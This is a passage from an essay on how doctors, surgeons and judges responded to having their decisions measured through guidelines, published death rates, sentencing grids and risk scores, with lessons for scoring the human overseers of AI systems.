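- left room for discussion, instead of arriving only as a document
- came with a plan and specific advice for improving.

Comparing doctors with the average of all their peers made no clear difference, and neither did letting them help write the plan. The second result is surprising if people accept measurement more easily when they have a say in it. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, contrary to what the reviewers expected. Most of these findings come from comparisons between trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them. Only 133 of the 292 trials had a low risk of bias.

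The gains were largest for doctors who started from a low level, so feedback has the least to offer an overseer who is already good. An AI's accuracy could serve as the target, but a report generated by software would not come from a trusted colleague. The trials also measured whether doctors' practice improved, not whether they accepted the feedback, so a doctor who resented it still counted as improved if they prescribed better afterwards. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, likewise found that feedback reduces antibiotic prescribing, with large differences between trials.

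### How guidelines became normal

After AHCPR withdrew, other bodies kept writing guidelines. *The rationale for primary spine care employing biopsychosocial, stratified and diagnosis-based care-pathways* describes some of them as payers and others as professional groups that wanted to protect their territory. *Recent clinical practice guidelines for the management of low back pain* compares 22 back-pain guidelines, including one from the North American Spine Society, whose surgeons had fought a government guideline. This fits well with Freidson's account of a profession that keeps control through an elite who write its standards.

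In *The Gold Standard* (2003), the sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg distinguish procedural standards, which specify the steps to take, from performance standards, which specify the result to achieve. Guidelines are procedural. They argue that a standard works only if the people who use it have some freedom to adapt it to the case in front of them, so a doctor who adapts a guideline is not defying it. They also argue that standards can strengthen a profession. For example, Dutch insurance physicians, who assess disability claims and had little prestige, used guidelines to make their judgments look more objective to critics, as Porter would predict.

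A score against an AI is closer to a performance standard than to a guideline. It doesn't prescribe how overseers reach their decisions, so it leaves them more freedom. But it is also harder to accept, because nobody can be right every time, while a doctor can always follow a guideline's steps.

Guidelines helped doctors in several ways, and they also helped patients. Greenhalgh, Howick and Maskrey (2014), in *Evidence based medicine*, credit the 1990 British asthma guidelines with increasing the use of inhaled steroids, after which illness and deaths fell. A later British guideline on preventing blood clots after surgery significantly reduced them.

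An audit of 18 patients admitted to one hospital in 24 hours found that 3,679 pages of national guidelines applied to their immediate care. Reading them would have taken about 122 hours, or nearly seven hours per patient. Most guidelines assume one disease, but those 18 patients had 44 diagnoses, and following the guideline for one condition can make another worse. Inexperienced doctors, partly from fear of lawsuits, may follow computer prompts mechanically and never develop the judgment to know when a rule doesn't fit. An overseer who learned the job by accepting an AI's answers could also fail to develop the judgment to know when an answer doesn't fit.

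### Paying for adherence

In 2004 Britain introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which awards general practices points, and therefore money, when enough of their patients have the recommended checks and treatments. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that blood pressure control improved significantly, especially in poorer areas. But staff without clinical training did much of the work of calling patients in, and on-screen prompts kept interrupting consultations. If a patient who came for a diabetes check mentioned a serious symptom of something else, the doctor, busy filling in the template, might neither record it nor act on it.

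The scheme also let practices exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable. This rule was sensible, but it made it possible for practices to improve their scores by choosing which patients to count. *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom* (Doran et al., 2006) found little abuse in the first year. The typical practice excluded about 6% of patients, and about 1% of practices excluded more than 15%. Some of the practices with high exclusion rates may have had unusual patients, but the payments gave them a reason to exclude difficult ones.

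A payment rule can also reward the wrong act even when nobody cheats. Suppose a practice earns money for the share of eligible patients who take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A doctor who explains the small benefit to a 74-year-old woman and accepts her decision to decline lowers the practice's score. Greenhalgh and colleagues endorse a different measure, proposed in *JAMA*, which counts the patients who took part in an informed decision, whatever they chose. Paying overseers for agreeing with an AI would have the same flaw as the statin target.

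### When the guideline was wrong

Cabana and colleagues found the highest rate of disagreement, 91%, over ribavirin. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended this antiviral drug in 1993 for high-risk infants with a common lung infection. In 1996 the academy said only that doctors might consider it, and in 2006 it advised against routine use. If a hospital had scored its doctors on adherence to the guideline in 1994, those who trusted their own reading of the evidence would have scored lowest.

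The loudest critics of a standard may not be looking where its errors are. The surgeons had no reason to look for the mistake in the back-pain guideline, which was its first choice of painkiller, acetaminophen (also called paracetamol). In 2014 a large Australian trial found that patients with acute back pain recovered no faster on it than on a placebo.

Studies of old Medicare records had linked early antibiotics with fewer deaths from pneumonia, so Medicare and the main American hospital accreditor began to measure how many pneumonia patients got them within four hours of arrival. Emergency doctors objected that pneumonia often takes longer than that to diagnose, and that colleagues would give antibiotics to people who didn't have it. Kanwar and colleagues (2007) compared admissions at one hospital before and after it adopted the rule. Among patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia,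 the share who turned out to have it fell from about 76% to 59%. The doctors' objection was specific enough for anyone to check against the records. The organizations responsible for the measure extended the limit to six hours and later dropped it.

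## Surgeons and published death rates

A guideline score shows whether a doctor took the recommended step. Ernest Codman, a surgeon at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, thought hospitals should find out whether the patient got well. From about 1910 he campaigned for them to follow up every case, and he published his own results to show it could be done. Eighty years later, the death rates of New York State's heart surgeons were published by name, whether or not the surgeons agreed.

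### Codman's end result cards

*A Study in Hospital Efficiency* (Codman, 1918) describes a card kept for each patient. It recorded the symptoms, the diagnosis the surgeon acted on, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis and the result each year afterwards. If the result was less than perfect, the reviewer marked the card with one or more causes. Four of these were errors of skill, of judgment, of care or equipment, and of diagnosis. Others were an unconquerable disease, the patient's refusal of treatment, and a calamity surgeons had no known way to control.

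The first patient at the small hospital Codman opened in 1911 was a 35-year-old man with attacks of painful indigestion. Codman operated expecting an ulcer, found none and took out a normal appendix. Three years later the man was well, but Codman still marked the case as an error of diagnosis. He published summaries of all 337 patients from the hospital's first five years and recorded 123 errors.

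The main difficulty in scoring surgeons by results is separating the surgeon's failings from the patient's bad luck, and Codman's codes did this. Donabedian (1989) notes in *The End Results of Health Care* that Codman never thought of adjusting statistically for how ill his patients were, perhaps because he judged each case individually. But Codman assessed his own cases. He admitted that readers had only his word for the assessments, and he wanted hospital trustees to audit surgeons' results as they audited the accounts.

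Codman thought his colleagues were reluctant because few surgeons had results so much better than everyone else's that they would want a comparison, the work was slow, and nobody would pay for it. He expected his own results to compare well. In 1914, to protest against promotion by seniority, he resigned from the Massachusetts General and, on the day he heard that it had accepted his resignation, applied to be its surgeon-in-chief on the grounds that his patients had done better than other surgeons'. The next year, at a medical society meeting he chaired, he unveiled a cartoon that showed Boston's wealthy residents as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs to Harvard's doctors while the trustees wondered whether to tell the truth.

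Codman lost friends, income, his teaching post at Harvard and the chair of the society. His own hospital was on average no more than half full, and in 1919 he came back from war service in debt. Donabedian thinks some of Codman's actions were needlessly provocative, so it is hard to tell how much he was punished for measuring surgeons and how much for insulting them. By Codman's own account, the Massachusetts General was by then keeping end result cards, so it evidently accepted the records, though it had not let him use them to claim a senior colleague's job.

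### New York's bypass reports

In 1988 New York's health commissioner saw figures showing that death rates after heart surgery varied widely between hospitals. The hospitals with higher rates might have had worse surgeons or sicker patients, so in 1989 the state began collecting detailed records on bypass operations, in which a surgeon grafts a blood vessel to carry blood around a blocked artery.

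Risk adjustment uses such records to allow for differences between patients. Statisticians use facts such as age and other diseases to estimate each patient's chance of dying, based on what happened to similar patients across the state. They add up these chances for one surgeon's patients to get the expected number of deaths, which is roughly how many of those patients an average surgeon would have lost. The surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, multiplied by the state's overall death rate. The table compares two invented surgeons in a state where 3% of bypass patients die.

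| | Adams | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 1% risk | 150 | 190 |
| Patients with an 8% risk | 50 | 10 |
| Expected deaths | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Observed deaths | 5 | 4 |
| Crude death rate | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.7% | 4.4% |

Brook lost fewer patients than Adams, but more than an average surgeon would have lost with the same easy cases.

Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996) give the health department's account in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*. In 1990 the department published death rates for hospitals but withheld surgeons' names. *Newsday* sued for the names under the state's freedom of information law. The department fought the suit because a single surgeon did too few operations a year for the rate to mean much. It lost, and *Newsday* published the names in December 1991.

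Surgeons were furious. The state's Cardiac Advisory Committee voted overwhelmingly to advise hospitals to submit their data in a form that hid who had operated. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed in 1992 that the state would combine three years of data and name only surgeons with at least 200 operations at one hospital. This only partly met the sound objection that chance can distort a surgeon's death rate. An average surgeon with 200 patients and a 3% death rate could still lose anywhere from two to 11 of them by chance.

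Surgeons also suspected that the data on patients' illnesses were inaccurate. The department compared samples of the data with the medical records and found no statistically significant difference in the expected death rates. The surgeons' last objection was that colleagues would start turning away the sickest patients.

### Did publication save lives?

California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* reports a study of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, in which deaths after bypass surgery fell 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state.

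Massachusetts did not publish death rates, yet it improved about as much as New York. Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, looked at all 12 hospitals doing heart surgery there, apart from a veterans' hospital. The share of bypass patients who died in hospital fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.3% in 1994, and the risk-adjusted fall was 42%. Much of New York's improvement would therefore probably have happened without published death rates. However, Hannan's later study, *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, found lower risk-adjusted death rates in regions with public reporting or organised improvement programmes. New Jersey was the only one to start its programme during the study, between 1994 and 1999, and the only one with a significant further fall. Hannan had also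 worked on New York's reports, and one state is a small sample, but the timing suggests that New Jersey's programme may have helped.

*The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that patients who chose a top-performing surgeon or hospital from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter. Hardly any patients seem to have used the reports to choose, however. Good scores did not bring surgeons or hospitals more patients, and Chassin and colleagues had earlier found no shift of patients away from hospitals with high death rates.

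The reports seem to have affected surgeons more than patients. Surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report came out. Pennsylvania began naming surgeons in its reports in 1992. In *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) found that surgeons there responded four times as strongly to learning something new about their own performance as they did to the reports' effect on demand. If AI overseers are similar, showing them their own scores could bring much of the benefit of publishing them.

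### The patients surgeons turned away

Risk adjustment can only allow for what the database records, and a surgeon who examines a patient knows more than that. Suppose 15 of Adams's 50 high-risk patients are frail in ways the records miss. Their true risk of death is 15% and the other 35 patients' is 5%, so the average is still 8%. A surgeon of average skill who treated everyone would expect a risk-adjusted rate of 3%. The same surgeon, without operating any better, would lower that rate to about 2.3% by refusing the 15 frail patients.

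Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, add that surgeons can benefit from refusing sick patients even when risk adjustment is right on average. Weak surgeons look more like good ones if they stick to easy cases. A cautious surgeon may also fear an unlucky run of deaths that ruins their reputation more than they value an equally lucky run.

In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein in Pennsylvania, 63% of heart surgeons said published death rates had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Of the cardiologists who referred patients to them, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Surgeons who disliked publication had a reason to exaggerate, but the cardiologists were describing other people's behaviour. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, cites a question put to New York surgeons about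 two operations of equal risk. In response, 66% were less likely to take on the bypass, which would count in the published figures, than the repair of a torn aorta, which would not.

Dranove and colleagues then compared patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994, using Medicare records of bypass patients and of about 1.8 million older people who had had heart attacks. Surgeons can choose who gets a bypass but not who has a heart attack, so if bypass patients became healthier in the two reporting states while heart attack patients did not, selection was the likely reason.

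They did find that bypass patients became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, judged by their hospital use in the year before, while heart attack patients did not. Heart attack patients as a group became slightly more likely to get a bypass, but all the extra operations went to the healthier ones. Doctors also gave the sicker ones less angioplasty, which opens the artery with a balloon, so it did not make up for the difference.

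Among these sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks also became more common. The evidence on deaths was weaker, because deaths among sicker patients rose significantly in only one of the two versions of the analysis. One benefit of the reports was that more of the sickest heart attack patients ended up at teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data covered only two years of reporting in Pennsylvania, so surgeons may have become less cautious later.

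These results are compatible with the fall in New York's bypass deaths. A bypass death rate counts only people who had the operation, so it can improve even as more of the patients who are refused surgery get worse. The study reported by California Healthline looked for one kind of avoidance and found that the share of New York bypass patients who had their operation in another state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. But that figure excludes patients who never had the operation.

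Similar worries arose when states began to report on doctors who insert coronary stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. According to the 2026 review, several studies have found that high-risk patients in states with mandatory reporting are less likely to have blocked arteries reopened. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory* covers patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. Those in reporting states were less likely to get a mechanical pump to support the heart, and more likely to die in hospital. Among patients whose shock followed a heart attack, however, the difference in deaths was not significant. The states may also differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison over time by Dranove and colleagues.

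Surgeons objected first to small numbers, then to inaccurate data, and then to case selection. The third objection was right, though the profession might seem to have found a new complaint whenever officials answered the previous one. Surgeons themselves turned patients away, so the profession was warning the public about its own members.

### British surgeons publish their own results

At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, babies died after heart operations that they might have survived with more skilled surgeons elsewhere. The scandal led to an inquiry, which increased the pressure on British heart surgeons to show their results. Their professional society already ran a national register, which had published yearly figures since 1994.

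The society's first published results for individual surgeons revealed very little. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* explains that the 2003 report gave no death rates by name. It listed each surgeon with a comment on whether they met the society's standard, which was to fall within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. The standard protected surgeons from being shamed for bad luck, but it would have protected many bad surgeons too. A surgeon with 200 patients and four expected deaths could have lost more than ten patients and still met it.

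*The Guardian* then used the Freedom of Information Act to ask every hospital with a heart surgery unit for its surgeons' death rates, in whatever form they had them, and published the results, only some of which were adjusted for risk. In both countries, a newspaper used the law to get more than the profession or the state had planned to release. A public hospital that promises to keep scores confidential for the people who oversee its AI may not be able to keep that promise.

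In 2002, the Oxford surgeon Stephen Westaby warned that the sickest patients would suffer. His paper, *League tables, risk assessment and an opportunity to improve standards*, cited unpublished data from the surgeons' society showing that 90% of British heart surgeons were declining high-risk cases. But Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues, in *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes*, found no sign that fewer high-risk patients were having surgery. They followed 25,730 bypass patients of 30 surgeons in northwest England over eight years. The death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, although the patients' predicted risk rose from 3.0% to 3.5%.

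Part of that rise in predicted risk could come from more thorough recording of patients' illnesses, which would make any surgeon's adjusted results look better. The study also counted only people who had an operation, and it had no comparison region. Still, the study is better evidence than an opinion survey, and it makes it unlikely that surgeons refused risky patients on a large scale. British surgeons may have had less to fear than New York's, because they ran the register and had set a standard that was hard to fail.

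The society later went much further, claiming that publication had improved risk-adjusted death rates by 50% and shown that over 99% of heart surgeons performed satisfactorily, according to Digital Health's *Heart surgeons call for more public data*. Death rates in Massachusetts fell steeply without publication, which is a good reason to doubt the first claim. The second depends on what counts as satisfactory, and almost every surgeon would pass a test like the one from 2003.

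Even so, surgeons who had once published only pass-or-fail results were now urging other specialties to follow their example. The National Health Service later asked for individual consultants' results in ten specialties, according to *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*. New York's reporting system also survived, and the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* still describes it as a way to assess hospitals and surgeons over time.

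### Passing on the hard cases

An overseer of AI can often choose cases as well, by picking from a shared queue, asking for a second opinion or referring a scan to a specialist. Suppose an AI misreads 50 of 1,000 scans, including 30 of the 100 hardest. An overseer passes those 100 to a colleague and accepts the AI's answer on the other 900 without looking. The overseer's signed reports will be 97.8% accurate. A hospital that compared that figure with the AI's 95% accuracy on all 1,000 scans would think the overseer had added 2.8 percentage points.

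Comparing the overseer with the AI on the same 900 scans gives the correct value added, which is zero. Scoring against an AI is easier than scoring surgeons in this respect, because the AI has read the same scans, so nobody has to estimate how hard they were. But the overseer still has a reason to avoid cases where an override might go wrong. If they would have overridden the AI on 20 of the hard scans and been right on eight and wrong on 12, passing those scans on avoids a net loss of four correct answers.

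Referring hard scans may be good for patients if the colleague is better at reading them, just as some of New York's sickest patients were probably better off at a teaching hospital. It is bad for patients if the overseer would have been right on 12 of the 20 but refers them for fear of a bad run. Given how surgeons have behaved, it is reasonable to expect this of overseers, though an overseer who refers a scan is less to blame than a surgeon who refuses to operate.

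A hospital could assign scans at random and record every referral. It could also count the errors on all 1,000 scans, whoever signed them, much as Dranove and colleagues followed everyone who had a heart attack. Codman suggested in 1918 that hospitals might have to pay for the care of patients whose recovery was so doubtful that "practical" men saw no credit or profit in treating them.

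## Judges and statistics about their decisions

New York State could count whether a patient lived or died after an operation, but few court rulings have a result that clear. If one judge sends a robber to prison for four years and another would have chosen eight, no later event shows which was right. Governments and researchers have therefore compared judges' decisions with a written rule, with their colleagues' decisions, or with a forecast of what a defendant would do.

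Some of the early evidence came from American judges themselves. In 1974 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, published a study in which 50 judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same offenders on paper. For one extortionist, the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years and no fine.

### The sentencing grid

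Congress responded to such differences in 1984 by creating the US Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge looks up the sentence on a grid with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the offender's criminal record. In recent editions, robbery starts at level 20. Robbing a bank adds two levels, brandishing a gun adds five, and a prompt guilty plea usually takes off three, which leaves level 24. The range is then 51 to 63 months for a first offender and 100 to 125 months for someone in the column for the longest records. Before the guidelines, a judge could have given an armed bank robber anything from probation to 25 years.

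Judges could depart from the range if a case had some feature that the commission hadn't adequately considered, much as Meehl's clinician could overrule a formula after learning that the subject had broken his leg. Judges who departed had to give their reasons, and the losing side could appeal.

More than 200 federal trial judges ruled the federal sentencing guidelines unconstitutional in little over a year. They held that Congress had given too much of its power to the commission that wrote the guidelines, or that judges who sat on the commission were compromising the independence of the courts. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by eight votes to one in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). Judges also complained, rightly, that the guidelines moved some of their discretion to prosecutors, who are a party to the case. Prosecutors choose the charge, and under a strict grid the charge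 largely determines the sentence.

The sentencing guidelines did make sentences depend less on which judge heard the case. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17% to 11%.

Judges regained their discretion in 2005 through *United States v. Booker*, a Supreme Court ruling that had little to do with their expertise. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing enough crack cocaine for a guideline sentence of up to 262 months. The judge then found that Booker had dealt in a further 566 grams and sentenced him to 360 months. The Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, and it made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the guideline range, but they may sentence outside it.

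The differences between judges then grew again. Yang (2014) found that before *Booker*, a defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average served 2.8 months longer. After further rulings confirmed the judges' freedom, the difference was 5.9 months. Some of the new variation may have come from judges fitting sentences better to individual offenders, which this kind of measure can't detect.

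### Judges' names sent to Congress

In 2003, while the guidelines were still binding, Congress began collecting files on the judges who departed from them. Tom Feeney, a Florida Republican, proposed the change as an amendment to a child protection bill. According to the Judicial Conference of the United States, the version the House passed in March would have let judges give lighter sentences only on grounds the commission had specifically identified.

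*Chief Justice Attacks a Law as Infringing on Judges* (Greenhouse, 2004) reports that the law as passed required the commission to make departures below the guidelines substantially rarer. The commission also had to record each judge's departures and send the records to the attorney general, who had to pass them to the judiciary committees of both houses. ABA Journal's *Second Effort* adds that appeal courts would now review sentences below the guidelines afresh, with less deference to the trial judge. In July, Attorney General John Ashcroft ordered federal prosecutors to report every such sentence. The law also allowed no more than three judges on the commission, which previously had to include at least three.

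In the US Supreme Court's *2003 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2004), Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected to collecting sentencing data judge by judge. He accepted that Congress could change the sentencing rules, and had no doubt that data on how judges applied the guidelines, including their departures, could help it decide whether to do so. But Congress may not remove federal judges for their rulings, and Rehnquist thought that questions about named judges could look like "an unwarranted and ill-considered effort to intimidate individual judges". He also complained that Congress had not asked the courts for their views. Representative James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, replied that Congress had known of the judges' opposition and disagreed with them.

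The fear of intimidation was reasonable. Sensenbrenner's committee had already sought the sentencing records of James Rosenbaum, a Minnesota judge who had testified in favour of lighter sentences for minor drug offenders. Rehnquist also noted that the Justice Department could get information about particular judges informally and could appeal any sentence it thought too light. Prosecutors would therefore have learned little from the new files, but the files identified judges to politicians who had just demanded longer sentences.

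The Judicial Conference, a body of 27 judges, voted unanimously in September 2003 to ask Congress for repeal. UPI (2005) reports that it also pointed to a flaw in the measure. Most lighter sentences came from plea bargains between prosecutors and defendants, and very few judges reduced sentences on their own. If prosecutors had agreed to 20 of a judge's 30 departures, the file would show three times as many as the judge had chosen alone. An overseer's record could have the same flaw if the overseer made some of the overrides on a manager's instructions.

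Congress did not grant the request. John Martin, a federal judge in Manhattan, resigned his lifetime post that summer in protest at the sentencing rules. *Booker* later struck down the tougher standard for appeals but left the reporting duties in place. The new appeals, the reporting and the orders to the commission were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much the files changed sentences.

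### France makes comparison a crime

French judges got much stronger protection. Their courts traditionally publish no dissenting opinions, so the public rarely learns how one judge differs from another. In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine learning expert, published an analysis of asylum decisions. According to Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), some judges rejected almost every request and others very few, although the courts distributed the cases at random. Benesty also helped to create SupraLegem, a website where anyone could see these differences. Judges who had not commented on an advance copy of his analysis then sent him many emails, and a union of administrative judges published critical articles.

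A rejection rate doesn't show whether a judge is too harsh, because nobody has a reference answer for each case. *When Fairness Isn’t Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) raises this difficulty about statistical studies of refugee decisions in general. But if cases are assigned at random, two judges' rejection rates can set a minimum for their combined error rate. Suppose two judges receive similar cases, and one rejects 90% while the other rejects 50%. If they decided the same cases, they would disagree on at least 40% of them. If each case has one right answer, one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 40%. The rates don't show how many of those errors each judge made. The same calculation would work for two overseers who received AI outputs at random, even if nobody knew which outputs were correct.

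*Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, which Benesty later wrote under the name pommedeterresautee, recounts what the judges' unions told a government inquiry into publishing court decisions. Three of the unions cited SupraLegem as a warning. They feared that litigants would shop for favourable courts, that lawyers would ask more often for particular judges to step aside, and that the media and court managers would put pressure on judges who stood out. The Syndicat de la magistrature opposed removing judges' names, arguing that judges should not hide. Benesty insists that SupraLegem was a research tool for tax lawyers, that its makers never meant it to score judges, and that judges' names did not improve its predictions.

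The French parliament kept judges' names visible but banned anyone from reusing the identity of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their actual or supposed professional practices. The wording came from *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018). The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The sponsors wanted to prevent rankings that showed one judge to be more punitive than another, or more inclined to side with women.

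Opposition deputies challenged the ban before it took effect in March 2019. They argued that knowing more about judges' practices would make people more equal before the law. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the ban. It reasoned that profiles of individual judges could lead to pressure on them, or to litigants choosing their court strategically, and that either could damage the working of justice. It found that the ban did not discriminate between litigants or deprive them of a fair procedure.

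The court did not separately discuss the critics' main concern, that the ban restricted free expression. Langford and Madsen thought the ban clearly violated that right. Its wording covered academic research as well as commercial rankings, and even the traditional work of legal scholars who trace a doctrine to a particular judge. They also thought the ban had more to do with hiding variation and bias than with protecting judges from needless attack. They acknowledged one of the judges' arguments, that publishing figures about named judges pushed those judges towards the average. This is a serious objection if the unusual judge is right, because a judge who moves towards the average to avoid attention is no longer deciding the case on its merits.

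The ban has not ended research on individual judges. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used software to replace judges' names with code words before linking the judges to their rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on one judge's past rulings predicted that judge's decisions better than a general model trained on rulings by many judges. The best of them scored 92.85% on F1, a measure of predictive accuracy, while the general model scored 82.63% despite being trained on at least 20 times as many rulings. This contradicts Benesty's claim that names are useless for prediction, at least where the law gives judges a lot of discretion.

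Two of the judges sat in Lyon in overlapping periods. One placed 75% of children with their mothers and the other 65%. Their cases may have differed, and the models' facts came from judgments the judges had written themselves. Readers learn each judge's city and years, so a local lawyer might well guess which judge a code word refers to. Zambrano thought it impractical to give several judges the same file, as the Federal Judicial Center had done in 1974, because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

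Some judges want more protection. In May 2025 the largest judges' union, the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), complained that published names still put insidious pressure on its members. It argued that statistics make a presiding judge look lenient or severe even though a panel makes the decisions and its members change at almost every hearing. This argument is sound, and it also applies to hospitals or companies where several people review an AI's output together.

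The ban was still in force in 2026, when a criminal justice bill would also have removed judges' names from published decisions. According to an amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website, the aim was to stop anyone from profiling court staff with generative AI. In *Amendement n° 26*, left-wing deputies led by K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) replied that companies with enough money could rebuild the missing information, while citizens and independent researchers could not. Far-right deputies also wanted to keep the names, because judges rule in the name of the French people. The Assembly adopted the left's amendment and deleted the article on judges' names from its version of the bill.

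By contrast, TRAC, a research group that publishes government records, lists the asylum denial rate of each American immigration judge by name. In one recent entry, a judge denied 51.9% of 645 claims over almost six years, compared with 62.9% for immigration judges nationwide. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and have no lifetime tenure, so they have less protection than federal trial judges, but they get more public scrutiny.

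### What judges did with risk scores

Bail decisions are easier to score than sentences. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail, largely by forecasting what the defendant would do if released. A defendant who goes home then either returns to court or doesn't. As with the psychologists, a statistical formula can make the same forecast.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm on about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm used the charge, the defendant's criminal record and their age to predict who would miss a court date. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is called the selective labels problem. To address it, the researchers used the fact that some judges were more lenient than others. They took the defendants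 lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. Everyone left in the group had been released, so the researchers knew how they had behaved. Because cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, the researchers could fairly compare this group with the defendants strict judges had released.

In a simulation, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without an increase in missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. A model that imitated the judges' decisions also outperformed the judges, as Goldberg's equations had outperformed the clinicians they imitated.

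The judges in that study had not seen the algorithm's forecasts, but Kentucky's judges did see risk scores, which a 2011 state law required them to consider in every case. For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the default became release without a cash payment, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, followed more than a million cases before and after the change. If judges had always followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released without paying, but only 29% were at the first bail decision.

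Judges set bail quite differently at first, but releases rose only slightly, as did missed court dates and new crimes. Over the following years, judges gradually returned to their old habits. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

Overriding a recommendation to release a defendant was also safer for the judge. Kentucky elects its judges, and a judge may lose the next election if newspapers report that a defendant they released later committed a violent crime. A judge who jails someone harmless faces no such risk.

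In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. From the early 2000s, judges there received scores for offenders' risk of reoffending, and the lowest-risk drug and property offenders were recommended for punishments other than prison. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

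Judges' treatment of young offenders was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more, so age weighs heavily in the risk score, but judges have long been lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. If a judge spares a 19-year-old prison and the 19-year-old steals again, scoring the judge on predicting crime counts the decision as an error, though the judge may have accepted the risk deliberately. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason. The New York comparison is less open to this criticism, because state law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court.

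In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) came closest to scoring individual overseers against an algorithm. They estimated how well each bail judge in the study did when overriding the algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in those cases, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to dramatic events.

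The answer also depends on the quality of the tool. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used their randomised method to study bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county's risk score was a simple points system. Seeing it did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and following it alone would have made them worse.

None of these researchers had any power over the judges, and no judge's job depended on the results. The studies show how judges behave when they can ignore a score in private, as many did, but not how they would behave if each override went on a personal record.

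### Judicial independence and the overseer

American federal judges hold office for life, and Congress can't cut their pay. These protections exist so that a judge can acquit an unpopular defendant or rule against the government without fear. Because the protections serve the public, a judge who resists a measurement that could be used to pressure judges may be doing the job properly, an argument that surgeons and psychologists could not make to the same degree.

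There is evidence that judges respond to pressure. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013) found that elected judges in Washington State gave sentences about 10% longer for serious crimes at the end of the electoral cycle than at the beginning. Changes in the severity of the crimes are unlikely to explain the difference.

But pressure has to come from someone who can reward or punish the judge. Congress can impeach judges, and the Justice Department is a party to every federal criminal case, so Rehnquist had good reason to worry about either keeping files on judges. A law professor who counts custody rulings has no such power, though a newspaper could use the count to stir up a campaign against a judge. France banned comparisons of judges, which also keeps defendants from learning how much depends on the judge they get. It could instead have punished harassment of judges or kept the figures from officials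 who decide promotions.

Part of the argument also applies to overseers of AI. Their job is to protect patients, loan applicants and others, sometimes against the wishes of an employer who bought the AI to save time. If that employer keeps the record of overrides and sets the overseer's pay, the overseer is in much the same position as a judge whose file goes to the prosecutor. Good reference answers reduce this danger but don't remove it, since an employer can still punish an override that was correct but expensive.

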